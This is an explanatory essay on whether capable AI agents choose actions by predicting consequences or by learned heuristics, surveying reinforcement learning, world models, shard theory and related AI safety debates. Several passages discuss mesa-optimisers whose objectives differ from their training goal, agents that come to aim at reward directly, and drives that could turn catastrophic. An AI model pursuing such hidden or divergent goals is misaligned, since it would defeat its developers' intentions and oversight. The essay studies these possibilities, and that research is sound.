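# Do capable AI agents decide by predicting consequences or by learned heuristics?

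## What are the two ways an agent could reach a decision?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. A chess program is an agent, and so is a language model that operates a computer for someone. An agent's policy is the mapping from everything it has observed so far to its next action, or to the probability of each possible action. This definition covers only behaviour, so two chess programs could have the same policy even if one searches through replies and counter-replies before every move and the other looks up the same moves in an enormous table.

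To know what an agent will do in untested situations, we therefore have to ask how it computes its actions. There are two main ways it could do this. It may predict what each option would lead to and choose the one with the best predicted result. Or it may have learned from past success and failure which actions to favour in which situations, and choose them without predicting their consequences.

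The idea that intelligent behaviour rests on prediction predates AI. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of external reality in their heads and can use it to try out alternatives before acting. Tolman reported in 1948 that rats which had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. The rats could not have formed a habit of taking these shortcuts, because they had no past success with them.

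### Two corridors

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy so that the total reward goes up over time.

Suppose an agent stands at a junction. The left corridor leads to room A, where the reward is 10, and the right corridor leads to room B, where the reward is 5. A run ends when the agent enters a room, and the next run starts back at the junction.

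One kind of agent has a world model, which is information inside the agent that it can use to predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. In this example, the model contains only the facts that left leads to room A and right leads to room B. The agent separately keeps an estimate of each room's value. At the junction, it predicts that going left leads to room A, which it values at 10, and that going right leads to room B, which it values at 5, so it goes left. Planning means predicting, at the time of the choice, what each candidate action would lead to and comparing the results. If an action could have several outcomes, the agent weights the value of each by its probability. If the task has many steps, the agent repeats the prediction from every situation it has just predicted, so the possibilities branch like a tree.

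A second agent stores two numbers, one for each action, both starting at zero. After every run it moves the number for the action it took part of the way towards the reward it received:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the value. If α is one half, three trips to the left raise the value of going left from 0 to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. Three trips to the right raise the value of going right from 0 to 2.5, then 3.75, then 4.375. At the junction, the agent compares 8.75 with 4.375 and goes left. Each number is a cached value, a stored estimate of how good an action has proved, which the agent uses without working out why the action is good. The agent has no record that room A exists. In longer tasks, the update also includes the stored value of the situation the agent reaches next, so over repeated runs a distant reward raises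 the values of the early choices that made it possible.

In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, Morris and Cushman (2019) illustrate the same contrast with a driver on the way to work. A planning driver knows that a left turn leads to Cedar Street and that Cedar Street is the fastest route. A driver with cached values has learned only that "turning left at this intersection is good". The neuroscientists Daw, Niv and Dayan had already distinguished "caching" from "tree search" in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005). They considered caching weak because the stored values are cut off from the outcomes that produced them. A cached value is a forecast in the sense that it estimates how much reward will come, but it contains no information about what the outcome will be.

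Cached values are the simplest kind of heuristic, which here means a learned rule that favours or disfavours an action based on features of the present situation, without predicting what follows. An agent may have many heuristics. For example, the left corridor might have a blue door and a warm draught, and the right one a wider entrance. If training has left the agent with a pull of strength 3 towards blue doors, 2 towards warmth and 4 towards wide entrances, the pulls total 5 for the left corridor and 4 for the right. These combined pulls are heuristic votes, and the voting agent goes left to room A, as the other two agents do.

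### Having a model, consulting it, and judging what it predicts

Discussions of planning often conflate three questions: whether the agent has a world model, whether it uses that model when it chooses, and whether it evaluates the predicted outcomes by one fixed goal or by many influences, each active only in some contexts. An agent cannot use a model it lacks, but existing systems show that the answers can otherwise vary independently.

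*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes a world model, which is descriptive and approximates how things change, from a planner, which is normative and uses the model's predictions to pick actions that meet an objective. Different planners can use the same model, and some models have no planner, such as systems that forecast the next frames of a video. Many video predictors don't take actions as input, which limits their use for planning because they cannot compare going left with going right. Separating the model from the planner also helps in tracing errors, because the same behaviour can have different causes that need different repairs. If the planner in the corridors goes right, its model may have the two rooms swapped, or the model may be correct and the agent may rate room B above room A.

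The agent with two cached numbers has no world model, but an agent can have an elaborate one and still act without looking ahead. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes such an agent, Dreamer, a reinforcement-learning system applied to more than 150 tasks. Dreamer consists of three neural networks: a world model, a critic that estimates how valuable a situation is, and an actor that picks actions. During training, the actor practises inside the world model on imagined sequences of up to 16 steps. In the real environment, Dreamer takes the action the actor proposes, "without lookahead planning". The actor uses the world model's summary of the present situation, but Dreamer does not predict where each option would lead before choosing.

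Two agents can both have a world model but differ in whether they consult it when choosing an action. Dreamer grew out of an earlier system, PlaNet, which also learned a world model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), PlaNet used its model for model predictive control, in which the agent uses the model to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out only the first, and then plans again from what it observes. Dreamer does not plan at each step.

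An agent may not use accurate predictions even when they are readily available. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models the option of testing actions in a simulator before taking them. For the game and robotics tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment. OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, used it in about 21% of those tasks, and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick used it in more than 99%. On questions about images, where the simulator was a video generator, GPT-5 never used it. The experiment tested whether the models used an external simulator, so it does not show what predictive knowledge they had internally.

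Two agents can predict the same outcomes and still judge them differently. Imagine two planners that consult the same correct map of the corridors at every junction, where room A contains water and room B contains food. The first planner always scores room A 10 and room B 5. The second has a learned pull towards water that is active only when it is thirsty, a pull towards food only when it is hungry, and an aversion to enclosed spaces only when the light is dim. When they are hungry but not thirsty, the first planner walks to room A and the second to room B.

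An agent that decides by predicting consequences can also change its preferences, so a change alone does not show that an agent uses learned heuristics. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of the psychology and neuroscience, explains that even in the standard account, an outcome's worth depends on motivation. Water, for example, is worth more to a thirsty animal. A single formula that includes thirst would produce the same switch in preference. Learned heuristics can be distinguished when the influences on a decision don't fit any sensible formula, for instance when an agent's aversion to enclosed rooms disappears in bright light although the rooms are just as enclosed. Shard theory, a hypothesis about how training forms an agent's values, predicts contextual influences of this kind.

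### Mixed cases

Real agents can combine prediction and heuristics in several ways, and some of the combinations are probably more common than either pure form.

Heuristics can supply the options that a planner compares. Morris and Cushman discuss Dezfouli and Balleine's proposal that people plan over ready-made sequences of actions. Someone who picks "drive to work" compares its consequences with those of other options, and the individual turns then follow automatically. In a laboratory task with two successive left-or-right choices, such a planner has six options at the start: two single actions and four complete sequences. Once it starts a sequence, it makes the second choice regardless of what appears on the screen after the first. The vision-language models in the simulator experiment did something related on image questions, where they tended to form one guess and use the simulator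 to confirm it. This helped filter out bad guesses but could also entrench a wrong one, because the simulator would produce a plausible picture of whatever the model had described. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several hypotheses and comparing them. A planner of this type never evaluates an action that its heuristics did not propose, so its choice can be no better than the best option they supply.

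Heuristics can also score the outcomes an agent predicts. A simple program for noughts and crosses lists the positions that its possible moves would produce, looks up a stored estimate of the chance of winning from each, and chooses the move with the highest estimate. It predicts one step ahead and relies on stored estimates for the rest of the game. Dreamer's critic has a similar function during training. The imagined sequences stop after 16 steps, and the critic estimates all the reward that would come later. The planner in the corridors also used a stored value, because it derived room A from its model but looked up the figure of 10 attached to it. When a task is too long to simulate to its end, an agent has to stop predicting at some point and rely on a learned estimate, and any errors in that estimate carry over into the plan.

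An agent's deliberation may itself be a chain of learned steps. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) models thinking as a kind of action that earns no reward and doesn't change the world, but changes the agent's internal state and so its later actions. In the paper's example, an agent moves along a row of ten positions with a reward at the right-hand end. The agent has two internal states, and at first it walks away from the reward in one and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, it has learned to switch to the useful state and then walk. After ten rounds, it walks right from either state without switching.

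Hanna and Corrado prove two results that explain this pattern. The best possible policy contains no thinking steps, because each one only delays the reward. And a round of improvement will adopt a thinking step only where the agent's existing behaviour is already better in the state the thought leads to than in the current one. Thinking therefore helps an agent that is capable of useful behaviour it does not yet produce by default. In their model, a thought need not be a prediction. A chain of learned steps is planning only if some of the steps work out what the options would lead to and the choice depends on the result. A language model that writes "left leads to room A, which is worth more" and goes left because of what it wrote would be planning, even though a learned policy produced every word.

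Finally, an agent may plan on some occasions and react on others. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a controller to make that choice in navigation tasks. At each decision, the controller could either act instantly on a reactive policy's suggestion or spend time having a planner work out a route, with longer plans taking more time. The reactive policy was a group of neural networks, and the controller received a measure of their uncertainty. For continuous movements, this measure was based on how much the networks disagreed. The resulting agent reached its goals faster than agents that always reacted or always planned. When Labiosa and Hanna continued training the reactive policy on the planner's routes, the controller used the planner less and less, and eventually relied on the reactive policy alone. This shift of computation from the moment of choice to training is known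 as amortisation. An agent may also plan in some tasks but not in others. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the planning abilities of the language models it examined as piecemeal.

### Training method and decision method

Reinforcement learning calls the two approaches model-based and model-free. Model-based methods learn or use an explicit model of the environment. Model-free methods, such as the cached-value updating described above, learn a policy or a set of values directly from experience. You can't infer from the label how the finished agent decides, because a model-free method can produce an agent that predicts consequences and a model-based method can produce one that relies on learned heuristics.

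Dreamer shows that model-based training can produce an actor that picks actions without planning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes this as the general pattern when a policy learns from simulated experience: the results of optimisation are stored in the policy's parameters, so the agent no longer has to solve a planning problem each time it acts.

By contrast, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to look ahead even though its training was model-free and its designers had built in no explicit world model. The network had learned Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. To count as a planner, the network had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act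 under their influence. Bush and colleagues trained small classifiers on the network's internal activity to read off where it was going to push the boxes. They saw it form routes and replace them with better ones, and they could steer its actions by altering the internal plan.

Reward during training cannot show how an agent decides either, because it depends only on what the agent does. In the corridors, the planner, the agent with cached values and the voting agent all go left and collect 10. But their choices depend on different facts. The planner's choice depends on where the corridors lead and what the rooms are worth, the cached agent's on two numbers that only further experience can change, and the voting agent's on doors, draughts and entrances. If one of those facts changes after training, the agents that depend on it may choose differently while the others act as before. Labiosa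 and Hanna use a reactive policy that is close to optimal in the kinds of situation it trained on but may be far worse in others. Planning with a learned model has similar limits, because the model also comes from training data, but they cite earlier evidence that such models generalise better to unfamiliar situations than reactive policies do.

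## Which accounts of a capable agent's decision process are on offer?

AI safety researchers have proposed several mechanisms by which a highly capable agent might decide, mostly in online essays and debates. In each proposal, the agent has a world model whose predictions affect what it does, and in none does it decide by heuristic votes alone. The proposals differ on what evaluates the predicted outcomes, and on whether planning is a separate component or the combined effect of the agent's learned habits.

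### A search with a fixed objective

On the simplest account, a capable agent is a search procedure that serves one fixed objective. Ngo and Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, argued over a version of this idea in September 2021. Yudkowsky described the structure abstractly, as a search for something to feed into a pair of functions, one of which returns a result while the other scores it:

chosen action = the action a for which score(result(a)) is highest

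The result function is a world model, like the planner's map of the two corridors. For every choice, the agent uses this model to predict outcomes and a single scoring function to evaluate them.

Nobody has to write such a search by hand. Training searches through possible networks, and it may find one that itself searches through possible actions. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and four co-authors coined the term mesa-optimiser for such a network. Its objective can differ from the one used in training. In a later debate with Shah, Yudkowsky gave human evolution as an example. Natural selection favoured only genetic fitness, but it produced people with no inborn idea of it and no desire to maximise it.

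Yudkowsky expects capable agents to search because the world is complicated. A simple goal can call for very different actions in different circumstances, so a rulebook that worked as well as a search would need an unmanageable number of instructions. Suppose ten corridors lead from the junction and any of them may be blocked. An agent that looks up its move in a table needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries, one for each pattern of open and blocked corridors, while a planner needs a map and a way to see which corridors are open. The argument is weaker against heuristics that generalise, since "avoid blocked corridors" covers every pattern, and stronger where the right action depends on the way many facts combine several steps ahead. Ngo had suggested that a rule-like aim such as obedience might come as naturally to a mind as a goal about outcomes, but agreed that the world's complexity makes reasoning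 about consequences valuable.

Yudkowsky also argued from people's ability to reach the same outcome in different circumstances. If a person finds food in two quite different environments, something in the person must in effect be searching for movements that end in food. This argument works only if the environments are new to the person, because separate habits learned in each place would have the same result. Yudkowsky described humans as containing "fragments of consequentialism", not as tidy optimisers, and as succeeding to the extent that the fragments add up to something like a real search.

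Much of Yudkowsky's debate with Ngo was about how far a system could get without this. Yudkowsky regarded GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a huge collection of memorised shallow patterns. The two roughly agreed that patterns are shallow if the system fails on problems slightly unlike the ones it learned from. Deep patterns carry over to new cases, just as learning to drive red cars also gives a system the ability to drive blue ones. Yudkowsky thought science would need deep patterns, because a scientist has to invent hypotheses and then search for experiments whose results would differ depending on which hypothesis is true.

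He made a partial exception for mathematics, where he thought a system might be able to prove the ABC conjecture, a famous claim in number theory, by memorising a great many shallow proof patterns and searching very deeply. But it would still need an outer framework to direct the search, like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go.

Rohin Shah used the phrase "long lists of shallow heuristics" when summarising Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Ngo. In Shah's summary, plans with very large effects require an agent to forecast events, anticipate obstacles and look for ways round them. Such lists would probably not be enough for this, and would probably not scale to doing alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue intended goals, better than people do. Yudkowsky thought this wording conceded too much. He replied that a system that could do such research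 would be dangerous because the work is so powerful, however the system did it. His reply does not settle how the system would reach its decisions.

Shah agreed that high-impact plans need this kind of reasoning. He expected heuristics to become less and less shallow until they amounted to planning, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. Ngo likewise held that an agent's ability to reason about its effects on the world is a matter of degree. If Shah and Ngo are right, there may be no particular stage at which an agent stops relying on heuristics and starts to plan.

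The claim that capable agents search is also separate from the claim that they have one simple objective, and Yudkowsky's more recent work relies on the first but not the second. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* discusses the worry that current training methods will produce AI systems motivated by a mix of strange drives and heuristics, which earn high reward in training but lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems or unfamiliar conditions. Such an agent could plan very well and still judge its plans by many odd standards. The essay traces the worry to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and treats it as serious but less alarming than Yudkowsky does.

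### Shards that bid for plans

Shard theory is an attempt to explain how reinforcement would produce such a collection of influences. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started it as a research programme in 2022, drawing on hypotheses about how people learn from reward. A shard is an influence on decisions, learned through past reinforcement, that is active only in certain contexts. The usual example is a baby's learned desire for juice.

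The baby starts with no concept of juice. It builds a world model largely by learning to predict its next sensory inputs, and its inborn circuitry produces a reward signal when it tastes sugar. When the baby first tastes juice, the reward strengthens the mental activity that led up to the taste, such as noticing a pouch and reaching for it. At this stage the baby has an ordinary heuristic, which makes it more likely to repeat this activity when it sees a similar pouch.

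As the baby's world model improves, it comes to include a concept of juice, and the juice shard attaches to that concept. Shard theorists expect most shards to concern things in the world model and only some to concern raw sensations. Once the baby can plan, it might consider crawling to the kitchen and predict that this will lead to juice. The juice shard then bids for the plan, meaning it makes the planner more likely to choose that plan.

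Shards can bid for plans indirectly. If remembering the taste of juice has tended to lead to juice-getting plans, reinforcement will have strengthened the habit of recalling that memory at the right moments. Reinforcement won't have strengthened a trick the baby has never tried, however well it would work. By default, shards are more like habits of thought that steer a shared planner than planners themselves. The baby will also have shards for adults and toys, so it may start towards an interesting adult and then turn back for the bottle as different shards become active.

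Shard theory therefore allows for planning. The agent consults a world model, and many contextual influences evaluate what it predicts. Unlike the simple heuristics in the corridors, which respond to doors and draughts that are already there, a juice shard can respond to juice that exists only in a predicted future. *Broad Picture of Human Values* describes a person choosing a career by comparing several imagined futures and pursuing whichever wins a "popularity contest" among the shards. Predictions can also activate shards. Expecting a friend to be unhappy, for example, triggers bids for actions that would change that prediction.

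Shard theory lacks the detail needed to predict a choice. It has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding shards in a trained network. It also doesn't specify what form the bids take, how much weight each shard has or how the planner combines them. Suppose one shard backs plan X with strength 5 and two other shards each back plan Y with strength 3. The agent carries out X if the strongest single bid wins, but Y if the planner adds up the bids for each plan, because Y then leads by 6 to 5. Both outcomes fit the theory. Without a rule for combining bids, a shard theorist could explain almost any choice afterwards by supposing the right set of shards.

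Shard theorists do make a prediction about the long run, which is that some shards will gain power over others. A shard concerned with health might lead someone to avoid the street with the sweet shop. The craving for sweets then never arises, so it gets no further reinforcement, while the health shard does. A toy model shows how far this can go. Let the agent follow shard i with a probability that depends on its strength sᵢ compared with the strengths of all the shards:

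probability of following shard i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If the health shard and the sweets shard both have strength 2, the agent follows each half the time. If reinforcement raises the health shard to 5 and the sweets shard stays at 2, the agent follows the health shard about 95% of the time. In this way, an agent that began with many influences could end up strategically pursuing a few goals in every context.

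Shard theorists also hold that a trained agent will mostly care about things other than reward, as the baby cares about juice. Critics reply that this becomes less likely as training grows more varied. Few things accompany reward in every task, and an agent that pursues a stand-in such as juice loses reward whenever the stand-in and reward don't coincide. Varied training should therefore favour agents that represent reward and aim at it directly, which would make them close to the fixed-objective searcher. But developers would generally not want this result and can change the training to avoid it, so the outcome depends partly on what they notice and how well their changes work.

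### Heuristics that give way to a search

In *Value Formation*, Thane Ruthenis proposes that an agent begins with heuristics and later develops a planner that takes control from them. The agent already has a good world model. Each heuristic responds to some part of the modelled situation by recommending actions, and together the heuristics earn perhaps half of the available reward. A shared channel registers how strongly each heuristic is active, and this determines which one prevails when they conflict. The strengths have no common scale, so a heuristic whose strength ranges from 0 to 10 always loses to one whose strength ranges from 30 to 500.

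Fixed heuristics aren't enough in a sufficiently complex environment, so training eventually adds a general-purpose search, a single procedure that takes any goal and a world model and returns actions that would reach the goal. Ruthenis gives two reasons why training would not make reward the goal of this search. First, the agent may have no concept of whatever determines its reward, just as people in the Stone Age had no concept of genes. Second, a search that bypassed the heuristics could not use their practical knowledge, because the world model doesn't contain it. Training makes small changes that each have to improve performance immediately, so it would not make one that discards this knowledge.

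The heuristics start out directing the search. They can determine which problem the search works on, as when pain makes someone think only about how to stop it. They can interfere while the search is running, as when fear makes someone avoid considering certain plans. They can also override its result, as when someone staggers back from a sudden threat.

Over time, the search infers what the heuristics are for. It tracks when each one becomes active, simulates hypothetical situations to test how the heuristic would respond, and infers what outcome the heuristic tends to bring about. A set of heuristics for choosing chess moves would yield the goal of winning at chess. Once such goals are in the world model, the search can plan for them directly, and it merges goals that seem to serve a common purpose. In Ruthenis's example, a vain man who grew up wealthy likes expensive cars and silk pillows.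 The man concludes that he really values status, and from then on he would happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne.

The result can depend on the order of events. Someone who enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them, but rarely meets one, may conclude that they like spiders. If they then move to a country full of spiders and find that having one nearby frightens them, they may decide that they like spiders from a distance. If they had felt this fear from the start, they might have concluded only that spiders are mildly interesting.

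Ruthenis expects the process to continue because control by many heuristics is inefficient. An agent steered by whichever heuristic is active at the moment will undo its own earlier work, and checking a long list of contextual rules takes time. General goals also apply in situations that lack the cues that activate heuristics. In the limit, the agent has one objective, or perhaps a few abstract ones, and its search uses the old heuristics only as knowledge. In this account, then, the agent judges predicted outcomes by many heuristics early in its development and by one goal or a few later. The essay supports this with argument and hypothetical examples, and the whole account depends on the assumption that training produces a general-purpose search.

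### Deliberation without a separate search

Other participants in the discussion reject that assumption. On their view, deliberation is a chain of steps that are not themselves deliberate, with working memory carrying the result of each step to the next. Someone planning a dinner thinks of the guests, remembers that one is allergic to nuts, thinks of a recipe without nuts, and checks the cupboard for rice. Each step is a learned response to the one before. Through these steps the person predicts and solves problems, and so is planning, but the ability comes from a vast store of facts and skills rather than a compact algorithm. The responses used in planning are also closely connected to those used in social life or in judging beauty, so they could not separate from the rest and act as a unit.

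If this is right, the takeover that Ruthenis describes can't happen, because no component separate from the heuristics exists to take control of them. The motive for it is also doubtful. Someone who values time with their family will usually act on that value without first spending years working out a complete ranking of possible worlds. An AI system that wanted a successor with its own values could copy itself rather than risk writing down a formula that gets those values wrong.

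A defender of general-purpose search can accept much of this. Nearly all of an agent's complexity may lie in its world model, and the search itself may be quite simple. But the defender maintains that the search draws on this knowledge in roughly the same way for every goal, and that it can't use a skill until the agent has turned the skill into explicit knowledge. A young agent may also find it hard to condense its values into one objective, while a vastly more intelligent one may find it easy.

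The accounts differ mainly on whether the planning procedure can be separated from the knowledge it uses. If it can, an agent that learns the facts of a new subject should soon plan about as well there as it does elsewhere, and damage to the procedure should impair its planning in every subject. If deliberation is instead a chain of learned steps, the agent should plan well only in subjects where it has practised the relevant steps.

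Human versatility could come from a general procedure or from chains of learned steps. Yudkowsky pointed out to Ngo that people can design cars although evolution gave them no brain region for car design. A general procedure could explain this, but people might also have learned some very widely useful steps, partly from one another, and chain those together when they design a car. Such a chain does not require a ready-made search, because ordinary reinforcement can produce useful thinking steps, as in Hanna and Corrado's model. Their example is small, and how much such chains can do remains an open question.

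### A proposer and its assessors

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, describes another arrangement in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation*, in which one part of the brain proposes thoughts and other parts judge them. Byrnes presents this as a personal view of how the brain works rather than a consensus in neuroscience.

The proposer, which Byrnes calls the Thought Generator and places roughly in the cortex, settles on one thought at a time. The thought may be a memory, an idea or a plan, and the brain builds it from its world model within limits set by the senses. Learned Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, then each predict a particular signal. If the thought is "I'm going to eat candy right now", one of them predicts a sweet taste. Together the predictions form a scorecard, which inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and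 brainstem combine with current signals such as hunger and pain to rate how good or bad the thought is overall. If the rating is good, the thought persists and can begin to control the muscles; otherwise it disappears and the cortex produces another.

Byrnes argues that the brain compares many options one after the other, because each thought involves activity across most of the cortex and two competing plans would need the same neurons to be in different states at once. Someone thinks of going to the gym, then of going to the café, and keeps whichever thought seems better. Byrnes also imagines a small fish swimming left towards its cave when it notices a path to the reef on the right. The thought of turning right briefly replaces the thought of the cave. If the new thought seems worse, the old one returns, and an observer might see only a slight twitch to the right. Some evidence for this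 comes from hippocampal recordings, which suggest that a rat at a fork in a maze imagines one route and then the other.

The same machinery can turn a single pleasant experience into a long-term goal. When someone first tastes a delicious cake, their assessors predict too mild a reaction, and a signal from the brainstem corrects them. From then on, a vague memory of eating the cake scores slightly well, a far-fetched scheme for getting some scores higher, and a workable plan scores higher still. Thoughts tend to persist if they score higher than the previous one and vanish if they score lower, so the person's thinking moves towards a workable plan. If the person feels sick, the inborn circuits give the same plan a lower score.

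Byrnes calls this model-based in a minimal sense, meaning that the brain learns by trial and error and also uses predictions to search for good actions. The brain also uses something like cached values, because one assessor learns to estimate the overall value of a thought. The inborn circuits often use that estimate, but they can override it. Byrnes gives the example of an experiment with salt-deprived animals, in which this assessor predicts something bad while another predicts the taste of salt. Because the body lacks salt, the inborn circuits treat the prospect as good.

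Byrnes's account and shard theory both have many learned influences acting on plans, but they differ on the role of inborn circuits. In shard theory, these circuits affect decisions mainly by producing the rewards that form shards, while in Byrnes's account they also judge each thought as it occurs. For example, an animal that has only ever found salt unpleasant will seek it out when it runs short of salt for the first time. Byrnes's account predicts this change directly. Shard theory would need to add an inborn reaction to explain it, because past reinforcement would not have formed a shard in favour of salt.

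Byrnes also suggests how an arrangement like this could have evolved gradually. Some bacteria swim in a straight line and occasionally turn in a random direction, less often when conditions are improving. Evolution could have replaced the random turns with learned suggestions, and the check on present conditions with predictions about future ones. Each change would make the animal a little better at choosing by consequences. This is a possible biological precedent for Shah's expectation that heuristics will develop smoothly into planning, although Byrnes's account of how brains evolved remains a conjecture.

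### Where the accounts disagree

In every account, the agent uses a world model. The accounts differ in what evaluates the model's predictions, what does the planning, and what changes as the agent becomes more capable.

| Account | What judges the predicted outcomes | What does the planning | What greater capability brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-objective search | One scoring function | A learned search | A stronger search for the same objective |
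| Shard theory | Many shards, each active in some contexts | A planner that the theory does not specify | More influence for shards that act strategically |
| Heuristics, then search | Many heuristics at first, later one goal or a few | A general-purpose search | Control passes from the heuristics to the search |
| Deliberation as a chain | Many contextual values | Learned steps linked by working memory | More and better steps, with no takeover |
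| Proposer and assessors | Learned assessors and inborn circuits | A generator that proposes one thought after another | Better proposals and more accurate assessments |

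## Why might predicting consequences be costlier and harder to use than a heuristic?

Every account in the previous section gives a capable agent some ability to plan, but such an agent may still have good reason not to plan most of its decisions. Cognitive scientists, machine-learning researchers and AI safety writers have offered different reasons, which fit together into an argument with four premises:

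1. The number of possible futures grows so fast with each extra step that an agent can't check them all.
2. Predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach.
3. Much of what an agent knows is skill, which a planner can't read as explicit facts.
4. Training puts heuristics in place before a planner is useful, and does not discard them afterwards.

If these claims are true, an agent should act on its heuristics by default and plan only when the expected improvement in the decision justifies the extra time and computation.

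### The number of possible futures

Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues point out in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* that an agent with K options at each of N steps can choose among K^N sequences of actions. With 20 options at each of five steps, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million sequences. Even simple games are too large to search completely. One version of four-in-a-row, played on a board of 36 squares, has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions from which play can continue.

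A trained network can pick an action in one pass, the fixed series of calculations that turns an input into an output. Suppose that pass takes a millisecond, and so does predicting the result of one action. A planner that checks every sequence of five actions, with 20 possible actions at each step, has to make 20 + 400 + 8,000 + 160,000 + 3,200,000 predictions, which takes about 56 minutes.

Planners rarely need to search the whole tree. If a planner considers only the three most promising options at each of five steps, 243 sequences remain, which it can check in about a third of a second. Subgoals also shorten the search. Ten steps with three options each give 59,049 sequences, but a planner that knows a halfway point it should pass through can run two five-step searches of 243 sequences each. People often narrow down a plan in a similar way. Someone with a full diary who needs groceries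 will find a free hour first and then pick a shop near where they will be, without comparing complete plans.

Brute force therefore takes about K^N evaluations, and sensible planning can take far fewer. But to plan this way, the agent must know in advance which options are promising or where the halfway point is. Learned heuristics can supply that knowledge. An agent can also derive some of it by solving an easier version of the problem. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a guide.

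A planner can also save computation by looking only a few steps ahead, but then it needs a way to score the situations where it stops. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) reports tests of a planner on sixteen simulated robot-arm tasks. The planner looked five steps ahead and chose the actions that brought the scene closest to a target. In one test it used the simulator itself instead of a learned world model, so every prediction was perfect. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41% when the target was twenty steps away. Closeness was a poor score because a robot sometimes has to move away from its target to make progress, for example to position its gripper before grasping.

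When goals were distant, the planner using the learned model succeeded in 30% of episodes if it predicted five steps ahead and replanned as it went. Predicting all the way to the goal raised this to 47%, and giving the planner nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration raised it to 76%. The subgoals therefore helped more than the longer predictions. An expert supplied them in these tasks, but an agent acting alone would have to learn them or work them out.

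### Errors that build up

If each step of a prediction has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a ten-step prediction has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of being right throughout, and a twenty-step prediction about 36%. Assuming that any error ruins the plan is often too pessimistic, since a driver who wrongly predicts the colour of a traffic light can still get to work.

When a model predicts quantities such as positions, the size of the error matters more than whether there is one. The textbook-style survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rough upper limit on how large the error can become:

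error after H steps ≈ ε × L^H / (L − 1)

Here ε is the error the model makes in a single step, and L is the factor by which an existing error can grow in each further step. The formula applies only when L is above 1. If ε is 1 centimetre and L is 1.5, the prediction could be off by more than a metre after ten steps. Errors can grow like this when the model predicts the path of a ball bouncing around a pinball table. If L is below 1, as for a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl, old errors shrink and the total stays small. With the same ε and an L of 0.5, the total never exceeds 2 centimetres.

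Learned models also differ in how much their errors grow as they predict further ahead. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four such models. One was accurate over short stretches, but its errors then grew exponentially, while the errors of the other three changed much less. On a task with a spinning object, prediction errors fell over time, probably because the object came to rest.

Errors in the predicted situation also distort the predicted reward. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that a small one-step error can bias a plan's estimated total reward by an amount that grows with the square of the number of steps. For example, if the error in the predicted situation grows by one unit per step and shifts each step's reward by the same amount, the total reward is off by 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units over ten steps and 210 over twenty.

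Searching through more plans can lead to a worse choice, because a planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, which is often one that the model overrates. Suppose all plans are equally good, and the model's estimates of their value have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the model will overrate the best-looking of 243 plans by about 2.8, and the best-looking of 3.2 million by about 5.

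Planners can limit the damage from prediction errors by replanning as they go, as PlaNet did. Commenters on AI researcher Beren Millidge's essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* note that practical systems usually replan at every step. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes further remedies, including models that estimate their own uncertainty and planning at a coarser level of detail. For tasks that allow correction along the way, these methods weaken the claim that predicting consequences is harder to use than a heuristic. They help less when the first action is irreversible, because the agent must rely on its original prediction.

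### Skill that a planner can't read

Suppose someone camping in a forest hears a crunching sound at night and becomes alert without knowing why. They learned this useful reaction from experience, but they could not state the rule behind it (certain sounds, in the dark, in an unfamiliar place) or its purpose, which is to avoid being ambushed. If they knew both, they could use them to plan, for example by camping away from a noisy waterfall, watching for movement in the grass, or teaching a child what to listen for.

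Ruthenis argues in *Value Formation* that an agent's planner would begin with only "hunches" about the knowledge stored in its heuristics. Nothing in training pushes heuristics to store that knowledge in a common format that other parts of the agent can read. Making each heuristic's knowledge readable would take many training steps.

But a planner can use a skill without being able to inspect how it works. The camper can imagine a particular campsite at night and notice whether it makes them uneasy. This is slow, and they have to think of the right scene, but they can still use the reaction in their plan. Game-playing programs do something similar on a large scale. The search in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used moves and position scores from neural networks, without any account of how the networks produced them. So even if the premise is true and planners need heuristics, planners can still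 benefit from them.

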